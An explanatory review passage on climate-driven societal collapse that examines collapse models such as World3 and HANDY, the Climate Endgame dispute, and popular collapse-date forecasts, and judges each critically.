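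A diagram of this kind cannot give a probability because it has no quantities. Consider one loop: a bad harvest raises food prices, high prices lead to violence, and violence damages the next harvest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% smaller harvest raises prices by 3%, each 1% on prices adds 0.2% to violence, and each 1% of extra violence cuts the next harvest by 0.1%. Going once round the loop multiplies the original loss by

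3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06

so the feedback makes the damage only about 6% worse. If violence responded five times as strongly to prices, and harvests four times as strongly to violence, the product would be 1.2. Each bad harvest would then cause a worse one until something else broke the loop. The arrows and signs are identical in both cases, but one society recovers and the other does not.

To turn the map into a forecast, researchers would need to quantify all 105 links, along with the delays and thresholds. Richards and colleagues say that the threshold for starvation is well established, because the amount of food people need is known, but that the thresholds for conflict and emigration are not. They also found no empirical study linking starvation, conflict or emigration to the collapse of a modern society, so the last step in the argument is still a hypothesis.

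Kemp and colleagues suggest quantifying these risks by adapting the complex models built to understand the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Researchers could subject the models to standard disasters, such as several countries banning food exports at once, to see which regions would run short first. Kemp and colleagues expect such models to give only "rough probabilistic guides".

### Social tipping and derailment

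Some researchers think that societies, like ice sheets, can pass tipping points. In 2024 Viktoria Spaiser and colleagues reviewed the evidence for harmful social tipping, in which environmental stress sets off changes that reinforce themselves. They discussed five kinds: the breakdown of shared norms and trust, radicalisation and polarisation, displacement, violent conflict, and financial instability. Several could happen together. For example, a financial crisis could leave a government without money to help people displaced by a flood, which could make extremist politics more attractive.

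The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why this kind of change is so hard to predict. In his example, each person in a crowd of 100 will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the first person riots alone.

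These crowds would look almost identical in a survey. Two neighbouring governments could likewise look equally secure until one falls. For the same reason, researchers may never find a single temperature at which states fail, even if they learn much more about how states work.

Climate damage could also weaken a society's ability to deal with climate change. A government that has to rebuild cities and import emergency food has less money and attention for replacing power stations. The country's emissions fall more slowly, which leads to more warming and more damage. Researchers at the University of Exeter call this derailment. Laurie Laybourn and colleagues set out the idea in 2023, using a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation as their example, and the Exeter researchers returned to the subject in November 2026.

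Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and cuts this by 2 billion tonnes every year. Emissions reach zero in 20 years, after a further 400 billion tonnes, which adds about 0.2°C of warming. If disasters halve the pace of the cuts, emissions take 40 years to reach zero and add about 0.4°C in total. At a quarter of the pace, they take 80 years and add about 0.8°C. Disasters that derail the cuts would therefore add warming slowly, over decades, and would matter most if they stopped the cuts altogether.

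Climate damage might not slow emissions cuts, because people who experience it might demand stronger action. In 2022 Roman Hoffmann and colleagues found that unusual heat and dry spells in Europe made people more concerned about the environment and more likely to vote for Green parties, but only where economic conditions were favourable. That condition gives the derailment argument some support, since a serious climate shock would tend to worsen economic conditions. But an economic collapse would also reduce emissions directly, which would counteract the feedback.

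### The Climate Endgame dispute

The lack of good models led Kemp and his co-authors to propose a research programme in *Climate Endgame*. They argued that researchers had studied warming of 3°C or more too little given how likely it was, and had rarely studied cascading crises. In one review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 dealt specifically with extreme health effects or with wider crises such as famine and conflict. They called for research on extreme climate states, mass death and illness, and the fragility of societies, and for assessments that combine all of these. They also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

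They gave several reasons for concern besides the historical record. Climate change might trigger other disasters, such as a war between major powers, or cause failures in several systems at once. It could also hinder recovery from a catastrophe with a different cause. After a nuclear war, for instance, survivors would have to rebuild farming in a hostile climate.

Part of Kemp and colleagues' case holds even if collapse is unlikely. A cautious planner may want to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, which requires knowing what the worst outcomes are. They point to 1980s research on nuclear winter, which increased public support for disarmament.

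In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that researchers should study catastrophes but denied that the field had neglected them. They noted that the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 and its successor accounted for about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. They also objected to SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind the heat maps in *Climate Endgame*, because it assumes a world that has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100.

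Burgess and colleagues considered about 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 a more plausible high-end range. Economic studies estimate that this would cost roughly 2 to 15% of world output, and even in a pessimistic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries. Burgess and colleagues accepted that low-probability global catastrophes were still worth exploring in this range.

They also warned that predictions of catastrophe can do harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In a recent international survey, 45% of young people said thoughts about climate change affected their daily lives.

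Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios does not show how often researchers study catastrophe. A study can use a very high emissions scenario to calculate maize yields without examining how a maize shortage would affect a government. They conceded that emissions as high as those in the disputed scenarios looked unlikely, but said that lower emissions could produce the same temperatures if the climate is highly sensitive to greenhouse gases.

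Their main objection was that Burgess and his co-authors had treated catastrophe and high warming as the same thing. A fragile society might fail at a level of warming that a stronger one could handle. Kemp and colleagues named five layers in which things could go wrong: emissions, the response of the climate, the impacts, the fragility of society and the human response. Even if each had a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, they wrote, the chance of one somewhere in the chain would be about 5%:

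1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

This calculation assumes that one bad layer is enough to cause a catastrophe, but high emissions harm people only if the climate responds and the impacts reach them. If a catastrophe required an outcome with a 1% chance in each of the five layers, and these were independent, its probability would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The true probability must lie between these two figures, and the 99% is itself invented, so the 5% is not a reliable estimate of the risk.

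Later work has supported Burgess and colleagues on emissions, since both scenarios they criticised are above the range that scenario designers adopted in 2026. Their economic argument is weaker, because the damage estimates they cite come from models that do not simulate state failure. Kemp and colleagues are right that a low warming estimate does not rule out a catastrophe. But they have not shown how likely one is at 2 or 3°C, and they respond to the economic evidence mainly by pointing out its flaws.

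Despite their dispute, both sides want researchers to study catastrophes at moderate levels of warming, and both think that bad predictions can lead to bad policy. Kemp and colleagues proposed involving citizens in decisions about extreme risks as a safeguard against authoritarian responses. They also noted that even very skilled forecasters cannot predict geopolitical events more than a year ahead. They meant this as a warning against confidence that the future will be safe, but it is an equally good reason to doubt claims about when states will fall.

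## What do the models that do produce global collapse assume?

The few models that produce a global collapse assume that people depend on something that runs out or stops regenerating, and that they neither replace it nor cut back in time. In the best-known, World3, the usual cause is a shortage of minerals and fuels, and climate change appears only as part of a general pollution variable. In a model published in 2025, warming is the cause, because the model assumes that nature stops regenerating everywhere once the world is between 1 and 5°C warmer.

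### How World3 works

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It simulates the world as a single region from 1900 to 2100. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes its five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution.

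In the model, two feedback loops make population and industry grow exponentially. More people have more children, who become parents themselves 15 to 30 years later. More factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build further factories. Finite farmland, finite non-renewable resources and the build-up of pollution then limit this growth.

The "standard run" keeps the model's settings at their historical averages. According to *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021), this run ends in collapse because mining and drilling need a growing share of the world's capital as the best ores and fuels run out. That leaves less for farming, health, education and new factories.

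Invented numbers show how this turns growth into decline. Suppose each unit of capital that extraction does not need produces 0.4 units of goods a year. People reinvest a quarter of those goods, and 7% of all capital wears out each year. If f is the share of capital tied up in extraction, the yearly growth of capital is

0.25 × 0.4 × (1 − f) − 0.07

When f is 5%, capital grows by 2.5% a year. Growth stops when f reaches 30%, and capital shrinks by 2% a year when f is 50%. People could reinvest more than a quarter of the goods, but that would leave less for fertiliser and clinics.

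In World3, population overshoots because people take about 20 years to notice a change in life expectancy, and because the children already born still grow up and have families. The population keeps growing for a while after industrial output peaks, then falls as food and health care run short.

Doubling the resources in World3 does not prevent a collapse. Industry grows larger before it peaks, and pollution then damages health and harvests. Climate could enter the model only through this pollution, which World3 represents as a single worldwide stock of long-lasting harmful substances. The model does not include temperature or climate sensitivity. Herrington interprets the pollution crisis as the equivalent of climate change, which is a reasonable analogy, but World3 cannot be used to estimate how much warming would cause a collapse.

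Economists objected to World3 from the start. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that a scarce resource becomes expensive, which encourages people to use less of it and look for substitutes, whereas World3 has no price mechanism. The modellers replied that some of their scenarios already assumed much faster technological progress than in the past, and output still declined. The turning points in every scenario come after 2000, so critics are wrong to claim that the book predicted the world would run out of resources by 1990.

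### Herrington's comparison and the 2040 headline

Herrington, who worked at the accounting firm KPMG, compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with real data on ten variables, mostly from 1990 onwards. Each scenario had to match a variable's latest value and its change over the previous five years. The table shows how often each scenario fitted best, with ties counted for every scenario involved.

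| Scenario | What it assumes | What happens | Times it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Historical averages continue | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Double resources | Twice the initial resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and exceptionally fast technological progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, plus smaller families and a deliberate limit on industry from 2002 | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

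For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough to count. Graham Turner had found in earlier comparisons that the standard run fitted best, but it was not among Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios. An article on Resilience nevertheless described it as "still a good fit".

In both of the best-fitting scenarios, growth stops within about a decade of 2020. Only the double-resources scenario then ends in collapse, and Herrington left open which of the two the world would follow. The scenarios had barely separated by 2020. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), Herrington's earlier master's thesis, written under a previous surname, notes that a few more years of data could reverse their ranking.

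In July 2021 the news site Vice reported that growth would end within a decade and could, at worst, lead to societal collapse around 2040. Other outlets shortened this to a prediction that society would collapse by 2040. Herrington's paper gives no such date. The date probably came from the graph of the double-resources scenario, in which industrial output peaks in about 2035 and then drops. This was the worse of two scenarios that fitted about equally well. The modellers warn against using the declining part of the curve, and Herrington writes that the scenarios are not meant as point predictions and that the steepness of a decline has no predictive value.

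The pollution variable, the one most relevant to climate change, also fitted the data badly. Herrington compared it with carbon dioxide in the air and with discarded plastic. In the double-resources scenario, pollution was 20% too low by one measure and 65% too high by the other.

### The 2023 recalibration

Nebel and colleagues varied 35 of World3's settings, such as how long machines last and how quickly pollution takes effect, to make the model fit the data better. Their program tried 60 values for each setting in turn and kept the one that fit best. It cycled through the settings until the fit stopped improving.

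The table lists the eight data series and the typical error in each, as a fraction of the series' average. For industry, food, pollution, resources and services, the comparison uses yearly rates of change, because the model's units do not match those of the real data.

| Variable | Data | Error in the standard run | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | World population | 0.02 | 0.02 |
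| Industrial output | Index of industrial production | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | Calories per day | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Non-renewable resources | Fossil fuel use | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | Education index | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | Human Development Index | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | Global Footprint Network estimates | 0.46 | 0.34 |

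Overall the error fell by 18%, but the fit worsened for food, resources and welfare. An error above 1 for food means the model's figure for the yearly change is typically off by more than the average change.

Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116. A program that only minimises errors will produce such values if they make the curves match, so a better fit does not necessarily make the model more realistic.

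The recalibrated run still ends in collapse. Food production and population peak higher and a few years later than in the standard run. Industrial output also peaks higher, but slightly earlier, and pollution peaks about 50 years later. Nebel and colleagues date the collapse to between 2024 and 2030, the most precise date World3 has produced, and attribute it to a shortage of resources. Climate change therefore has almost no effect on that date.

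They also qualify those dates by saying that the connections in the model are "only valid for the rising edge", because people would reorganise their economies and societies during a collapse. They therefore say that the curves after the peak are not a useful basis for conclusions.

### Can data from the growth phase reveal a coming peak?

World3 has tracked some trends well for decades, and its supporters often treat this as evidence that the collapse will follow. The main objection is that a world about to peak and a world that will keep growing can look nearly the same until shortly before the peak.

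Suppose people extract 1 unit of a resource this year and 3% more each year after that. A total stock of 600 units would run out after about 100 years, and a stock of 1,200 units after about 122 years. The extraction records would be identical for the first 100 years, so we couldn't use them to work out which stock we had. World3 gives a little more warning, because extraction becomes more expensive before the stock runs out.

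Other models have the same problem. *How ecological feedbacks between human population and land cover influence sustainability* reports that its simulations with different settings often follow the same path at first but later reach different outcomes.

When Herrington's comparison covered the whole period since 1990, the stabilised world and the two scenarios that collapse all stayed within 20% of the data for every variable except pollution. Since the scenario without a collapse fit about as well by this measure, the good fit, like DICE's projections of growth, hardly changes the odds of a collapse.

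The most informative variables are those that World3 projected would already be falling or levelling off, and they are evidence against the model. In all four of Herrington's scenarios, food per person was already falling in the latest five-year period, while the real figure was still rising. Industrial output per person had almost stopped growing in the standard run, but in reality it kept growing. These differences are small so far and cover only five years, but they all suggest a later peak than the model's.

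In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a guest post on the blog of Ugo Bardi, a prominent defender of *The Limits to Growth*, Warm (2026) tested the recalibrated model by entering the settings from 2023 into the same program. The program projected that industrial output would fall sharply by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen. Warm is sympathetic to the model and suspects that the pandemic distorted the data used to recalibrate it.

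Warm then changed one setting, the initial stock of resources, from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, which moved the peak to about the present. He chose the new value by matching the model's industrial output to the number of motor vehicles the world makes. The date of the peak depends heavily on this value, but he found that vehicle production so far is compatible with any of three different values. He expects the figures for 2026 to 2028 to show which one fits.

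The predicted peak in industrial output has also moved before. According to Warm, it came in about 2010 in the original standard run, 2018 in the technical description of the model a few years later, 2020 in the version Herrington used, and 2023 in the recalibration. Revising a forecast is good practice, but we would expect the peak to keep moving to just after the latest data if those data contained little information about its timing.

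Defenders of World3 reply that its purpose was to show how a growing system behaves when its limits respond with a delay, never to predict a date. This is a fair description of the 1972 book, but it also means that nobody should use the model to support predictions of collapse "by 2030" or "by 2040".

They also point out that the overshoot is robust. Critics showed in the 1970s that small changes to the settings could alter the curves a lot. Turner repeated those tests and found that the model still overshot and collapsed. Nebel and colleagues got the same pattern when they varied the starting stock of resources and the weight given to each data series. These tests show that collapse doesn't depend on the exact value of one setting. But they don't answer the objections about prices and substitution, which concern the model's equations rather than its settings.

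Nebel and colleagues also see signs that the downturn has begun. The Human Development Index started to fall in 2019, the world death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, and the education index fell in 2021. All of this coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and they acknowledge that World3 cannot reproduce such short-term events.

The use of physical materials cannot grow exponentially forever on a finite planet. This is the strongest part of the defenders' case, and it doesn't depend on fitting curves to data. But growth could stop because people level off their consumption, because technology replaces scarce materials, or because of a collapse, and we cannot tell which from fifty years of growth.

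### The four equations of HANDY

*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* criticises World3 for having hundreds of variables and thousands of settings that nobody can check. HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics) has only four equations. In *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014) created it by adapting a model of wolves and rabbits, with people in place of the wolves and nature in place of the rabbits.

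C is the number of commoners, who do all the work, and E is the number of elites, who only consume. N is the amount of nature available, and W is stored wealth:

dC/dt = (β − α₁) × C

dE/dt = (β − α₂) × E

dN/dt = γN(λ − N) − δCN

dW/dt = δCN − sC − κsE

Commoners and elites both have a birth rate β of 3% a year. Their death rates, α₁ and α₂, are 1% when people have enough and rise towards 7% when stored wealth runs low. Nature regrows up to a maximum λ, at a rate set by γ, and regrows fastest when it is at half that maximum. Commoners turn nature into wealth at a rate set by δ. Each commoner consumes an amount s and each member of the elite κ times as much, but both get less once stored wealth falls below a threshold of roughly ten years' consumption.

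The simplest case has no elites and starts with 100 people and 100 units of nature. If people extract at the best rate, the population settles at about 75,000. Nature is then at 50 units and regrows 25 units a year, as much as people use.

Now suppose each worker extracts 5.5 times as much. The lasting supply falls, because people run nature down to a level at which it regrows slowly, and it can support only about 24,800 people. At first nobody notices, because each worker produces far more than they eat and the surplus goes into storage. By a rough calculation from the equations:

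1. The population grows by 2% a year and passes 24,800 after about 280 years.
2. At around 27,000 people, extraction outruns even the fastest possible regrowth, and nature collapses.
3. Stored wealth feeds everyone for about another 60 years, and the population climbs to around 90,000.
4. The stores run out. Deaths rise to 7% a year while births stay at 3%, and the population shrinks until almost nobody is left.

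Motesharrei and colleagues call this an irreversible collapse. But in their equations, nature can become extremely scarce but never reach zero, so whether it recovers depends partly on how the computer handles very small numbers.

Society can also collapse if elites, each consuming up to 100 times as much as a commoner, use up the stores while nature is still plentiful. The commoners starve, leaving nobody to work, and then the elites starve.

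The assumption of a fixed birth rate contributes most to these results. People in HANDY have as many children when they are rich as when they are starving, so only hunger can stop the population from growing. Even in the stable case of 75,000 people, everyone lives permanently on two thirds of a full ration, which raises the death rate to the 3% needed to match births. The world's actual birth rate has roughly halved since the 1960s, mostly in countries that were becoming richer and healthier.

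Motesharrei and colleagues also leave technological progress out of HANDY, reasoning that it helps people use resources more efficiently but also lets them extract more. They present the model as a tool for thought experiments and did not fit it to any real society. In the model, stored wealth can hide an overshoot until it is too late to avoid a crash. This is a useful warning, but the model gives no evidence about whether the world is in that position.

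### HANDY with climate change

*Carbon, Climate, and Collapse* (Savitsky, Burnett and Beckage, 2025) combines HANDY with a simple climate model. Of this small group of models, the combined model comes closest to predicting that climate change will end civilisation. In its simulations, every society that emits carbon eventually dies out, and the paper concludes that any emissions above net zero lead to collapse.

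The link between the economy and the climate is short. Each unit of stored wealth causes a fixed amount of carbon emissions a year, which Savitsky and colleagues call its carbon intensity. Plants remove some of the carbon, and the rest warms the planet. Warming then reduces λ, the maximum amount of nature:

new maximum = λ × [1 − 2Φ(ΔT − σ)]

ΔT is the warming and σ is the warming that ecosystems can tolerate. Φ is a standard S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when ΔT reaches σ. At that point the bracket is zero, so nature everywhere stops regenerating and people have nothing to live on.

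The 648 runs each used a different combination of settings and covered 1,000 years from 1850. In runs with emissions above zero, the population peaked around 2100 and fell below one person between 2394 and 2850, on average in 2544. Lower emissions and hardier ecosystems delayed extinction by up to about 500 years.

Anyone who expects collapse by 2050 will find no support here, but the later dates are not good evidence either, because the assumptions all but guarantee them:

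- **Carbon intensity never changes.** A society that starts with fossil fuels burns them at the same rate per unit of wealth for 1,000 years, however hot it gets. Carbon therefore keeps building up as long as anyone is left to emit it.
- **Plants are the only thing that removes carbon, and they remove very little.** With HANDY's usual value of 100 for λ, they can absorb at most 1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, about a tenth of current human emissions. In reality, plants, soils and oceans together absorb roughly half.
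- **All of nature fails at a set temperature.** The values of σ run from 1 to 5°C. The world has already passed 1°C, and plants have not stopped growing. With σ at 1°C, the formula even removes about a third of nature's capacity in 1850, before any warming.

Warming leads to extinction here because of the last of these assumptions. If nature kept even a small part of its capacity at high temperatures, a smaller population could survive. The fossil record suggests it would keep much more than that. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was more than 10°C warmer than now, and forests grew near the poles.

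The claim about "any" emissions also goes beyond what the simulations tested. Savitsky and colleagues tested no carbon intensity between zero and 0.2, which is about half the value that reproduces emissions to date. They acknowledge that they left out technology that reduces carbon intensity, but argue that it would only delay collapse unless emissions reached net zero. This is not generally true. If the world emitted 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and halved this every 30 years, emissions would never reach zero, but their total would never exceed about 1,700 billion tonnes. By UNEP's rule of thumb, this would add a little under 0.9°C of warming.

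One result of these models does not depend on exact numbers. Hardier ecosystems led to more warming in the end because people could keep emitting for longer before anything forced them to stop. A society that copes well with early damage may therefore wrongly conclude that its way of life is sustainable.

### HANDY with fossil fuels and minerals

The 2026 version of HANDY, *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, leaves out the elites and adds a stock of non-renewable resources. A larger stock allows the population to grow further and delays the collapse. With a very large stock, a society that will later collapse can look stable for a long time. The stock always runs out, so the long-run outcome depends on whether people can live on renewable resources alone.

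The condition for this is fairly simple. Let h measure how intensively people use renewable resources, B how much each person consumes, and K the maximum that nature can reach. A lasting population is possible only if

B < h < B + K

If h is below this range, people do not produce enough to live on, and if it is above, they destroy the resource. With B at 0.6 and K at 1, for example, the range is 0.6 to 1.6. Even within the range, the population may rise and fall in cycles or, in some simulations, die out.

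Other simulations tested late attempts to prevent collapse. In one society, cutting extraction by almost half shortly before the collapse only postponed it. Cutting extraction and consumption together prevented it, but would have failed if started slightly later. In another society, reducing extraction was enough. The model measures time in arbitrary units, so these results do not show how many years the real world might have.

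Lasting damage to nature makes collapse much more likely. The paper's summary calls collapse inevitable in that case, but in its simulations an otherwise stable society died out only if each person did a large amount of permanent damage. The paper concludes that collapse is possible and says realistic predictions about the present world are beyond its scope.

### Deforestation and the 10% chance of survival

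*Deforestation and world population sustainability* (Bologna and Aquino, 2020) concludes that humanity has less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse, and that the point of no return could be 22 or 130 years away, depending on one setting. In the paper's model, the loss of forests causes the collapse, and climate change is not included.

Their two equations have much the same form as HANDY's. P is the number of people and F is the area of forest:

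dP/dt = rP × [1 − P/(bF)]

dF/dt = gF × [1 − F/F₀] − aPF

In Bologna and Aquino's model, the population grows by up to 1% a year (r) until it reaches the number the forest can support, b people per square kilometre of forest. The forest regrows by up to 0.1% a year (g) towards its original area F₀ of 60 million square kilometres. People clear it at a rate a, which Bologna and Aquino calculated from satellite records of forest loss between 2000 and 2012. The population peaks when the shrinking forest can no longer support it, and then falls. Bologna and Aquino call this peak the point of no return.

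They consider 170 the most realistic value for b. The simulation starts in 2000 with 6 billion people and 40 million square kilometres of forest, which can support 6.8 billion people at that value. The model population therefore peaks below 6.8 billion, in about 2022. The real population passed 8 billion that year and is still growing, so the prediction at this value is already wrong. With b at 700, the model population peaks at roughly 10 billion in about 2130.

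Bologna and Aquino calculate the odds by assuming that people avoid collapse only if, before that peak, they learn to use energy on the scale of the Sun's entire output. This would require something like a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and captures its light. Energy use would have to grow about 40-trillion-fold, from 10¹³ to 4 × 10²⁶ watts.

In Bologna and Aquino's simulations, energy use alternates at random between growth and stagnation. During growth it doubles every two years, the pace at which computer chips have improved. On average, it takes about 180 years to reach the target. After many simulations, energy use had reached the target before collapse in fewer than 10% of runs when b was 700, and in none when b was 170.

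The 10% is therefore the chance of harnessing the Sun before the population peaks, under very generous assumptions about growth in energy use. If energy use grew by 2% a year instead, which is closer to its recent pace, reaching the target would take almost 1,600 years. Every other outcome counts as failure, including one in which people stop cutting down forests and one in which the population peaks because families have fewer children, as demographers expect to happen this century.

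The equations also assume that forests feed people in proportion to their area, but much of the cleared forest became farmland, which feeds far more people per square kilometre. Bologna and Aquino took this part of the model from earlier work on the supposed collapse of Easter Island's population. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* cites recent studies of the island's farming and of ancient islanders' DNA that have disproved this collapse.

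The odds of collapse are sensitive to the model's assumptions. *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability* (Aquino and Bologna, 2021), a later paper by the same two researchers, allowed population growth to slow by 1.7% a year, in line with the trend since 1960. The outlook remained poor with a low value of b, but more optimistic values raised the chance of avoiding collapse from between 10 and 20% to as much as 95%.

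## Why do researchers dispute confident collapse dates, and what odds do they give?

The people who proposed the best-known dates for the end of civilisation started from an extreme scenario, a policy deadline or a reading of the climate literature, then added their own judgement about what would happen to society. None of the dates came from a model that calculated a climate-driven collapse. The few researchers who have put odds on climate change permanently ruining humanity's prospects give about 1 in 1,000 or less. Those odds are also judgements, and they exclude any collapse from which people would recover.

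### The 2050 scenario

In *Existential climate-related security risk*, Spratt and Dunlop (2019) outlined a scenario in which the world is 3°C warmer by 2050 and governments lose control. The Breakthrough National Centre for Climate Restoration, a think tank in Melbourne, published the paper.

They reached 3°C by adding 0.6°C to the 2.4°C that a published fast-warming scenario by Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan gives for 2050. They added it on the assumption that carbon feedbacks, melting ice and clouds would amplify the warming more than they do in current models. They took the impacts from research papers and popular books, and the security consequences, including a possible nuclear war, from a 2007 scenario by American national-security figures.

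The phrase "a high likelihood of human civilisation coming to an end" comes from a sentence that gives no year and concerns unspecified "high-end scenarios". Spratt and Dunlop cite a 2018 report by the Global Challenges Foundation for it. In Science Feedback's *Claim that human civilization could end in 30 years is speculative*, the climate researcher Willem Huiskamp points out that the foundation offered no peer-reviewed evidence either. He also asks how anyone could call this outcome highly likely when the same sentence describes the destruction as beyond our capacity to model.

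The 2050 date for collapse came from news outlets. WHDH's *Changes needed or human civilization could come to an end by 2050* tied the "high likelihood" to 2050, and Euronews (2019) reported a good chance that society could collapse as soon as that year. Richard Betts of the Met Office, another of the Science Feedback reviewers, objected that even in the scenario, the process leading to collapse only begins around 2050 and takes a long time.

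According to Global News, Spratt and Dunlop meant the scenario as a potential outcome for planning, and a leading Canadian climate scientist called it plausible if countries fail to act. But the journalists were not entirely to blame, because Spratt and Dunlop call it a "probable but catastrophic future" in their discussion, although they never estimate its probability.

The scenario also describes some impacts as more severe than the research behind them supports. In it, 55% of the world's people face more than 20 days a year of lethal heat "beyond the threshold of human survivability". Betts traced this figure to a 2017 study by Camilo Mora and colleagues, who counted heat as deadly if it resembled past heatwaves in which some people died, although most people survive such heat.

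The early part of the scenario has held up fairly well. Spratt and Dunlop expected 437 parts per million of carbon dioxide and 1.6°C of warming by 2030. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 parts per million a year, the air will contain about 438 by then, and warming will probably be close to 1.5°C. The later part is less plausible because it has warming rise from 1.6°C to 3°C in 20 years, or 0.7°C per decade, which is more than twice the recent rate. In Hausfather's medium scenario, warming reaches only 2°C around 2050.

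### "Twelve years to save the planet"

The 12 years run from October 2018, when the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming, to 2030. The IPCC calculated that, to keep warming to that level with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030 and to net zero around 2050.

Calculations based on the carbon budget led to a similar estimate. The IPCC estimated that people could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming, or 580 billion tonnes for an even chance. At 42 billion tonnes a year, those budgets would last 10 and 14 years.

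Some people soon began to treat the deadline for meeting a target as a deadline for survival. An article on Resilience quotes a writer who thought the IPCC had given humanity 12 years before "the point of no return". In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change, though she later said nobody should have taken this literally.

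The science blogger Walker (2019), in *No Scientific Cliff Edge Of 12 Years To Save Planet*, replied that the IPCC had set no fixed deadline and had never predicted the collapse of civilisation. Walker notes that even in the IPCC's worst-case example, the world still grows enough food for everyone until 2100. This makes the example sound milder than it is, since the IPCC also described major conflicts and falling life expectancy, though it still falls short of a collapse of world civilisation.

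The world will now miss the 2030 target by a wide margin, so warming will pass 1.5°C. This is serious because several tipping points have central estimates near that level. But cutting emissions after 2030 will still make a large difference. Hausfather's low and medium scenarios both pass 1.5°C, but by 2100 they differ by more than a degree.

### Lovelock's forecasts

James Lovelock, a British scientist, proposed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. In January 2006 he wrote in *The Independent* that billions of people would die before the end of the century and that the few surviving "breeding pairs" would live in the Arctic. Two years later he told *The Guardian* that 80% of humanity would die by 2100.

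Lovelock relied partly on a simple model that he and Lee Kump published in 1994. In the model, ocean algae and land plants help keep the planet cool until the water becomes too warm for the algae and the temperature jumps. He later put the danger point at about 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which the air would reach in the 2050s at the present growth rate. The model did not include people, so the death toll was Lovelock's own judgement about how few people the remaining cool land could support.

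In April 2012 Lovelock told the American news site msnbc.com that he had been "alarmist" and had extrapolated too far. He still expected the climate to warm, but more slowly than he had thought.

Lovelock withdrew the forecast because temperatures had risen very little since 2000. That pause did not last. *Collision Course* (Spratt, 2024) puts warming since 2010 at about 0.3°C per decade, compared with 0.18°C between 1970 and 2008. Lovelock was right to withdraw the forecast, because he had never had good evidence for it, but a dozen years of slow warming were a weak reason.

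### Bendell's argument for inevitable collapse

Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, has probably done more than anyone else to spread the belief that collapse is certain. A journal's reviewers asked for major changes to his paper, which he considered impossible or inappropriate, so he published it himself through his university institute in July 2018. The paper drew hundreds of thousands of downloads and influenced the protest movement Extinction Rebellion.

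Bendell (2018), in *Deep Adaptation*, predicts "near-term" collapse without naming a year. In the 2020 revision he describes the movement around the paper as people who expect collapse in most parts of the world in the coming decades, or think it has begun. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Recent changes in the climate are non-linear, meaning that they are speeding up instead of continuing at a steady rate.
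2. Feedbacks drive these changes, so it is reasonable to think that people can no longer stop them.
3. The loss of Arctic sea ice, and possibly a large release of methane from the Arctic, will add a great deal of warming whatever people emit.
4. Harvests and fisheries will decline, which will bring starvation, migration, disease and war.
5. Societies will therefore break down, including those of his readers.

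Bendell supports the first three steps, which concern the climate, with many references, but he gives much less support for the last step. In the revised paper he writes that he has not proved collapse inevitable, because a proof would have to cover social, economic, political and cultural processes. He calls the inevitability of collapse a personal conclusion, drawn from his then-unpublished overview of those processes. He sums up his position as "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction".

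Some of his evidence is wrong or far from the mainstream. He cites a projection of more than 6°C of warming by 2100 on current emissions paths, about twice the median for Hausfather's medium scenario. He also credits Xu and Ramanathan with calculating a 20% chance of human extinction this century, but they estimated the probability of different levels of warming, not of extinction. He seems to have misread the publicity for their study, which gave a one-in-20 (5%) chance of warming that would be catastrophic or worse by 2050.

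### The critique by Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt

The fullest reply to the Deep Adaptation paper came from Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), three scientifically trained climate activists, some of them members of Extinction Rebellion. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, they accept that some form of societal collapse is plausible if governments do not act on an enormous scale. They deny that it is inevitable in the near term and criticise Deep Adaptation's climate science point by point.

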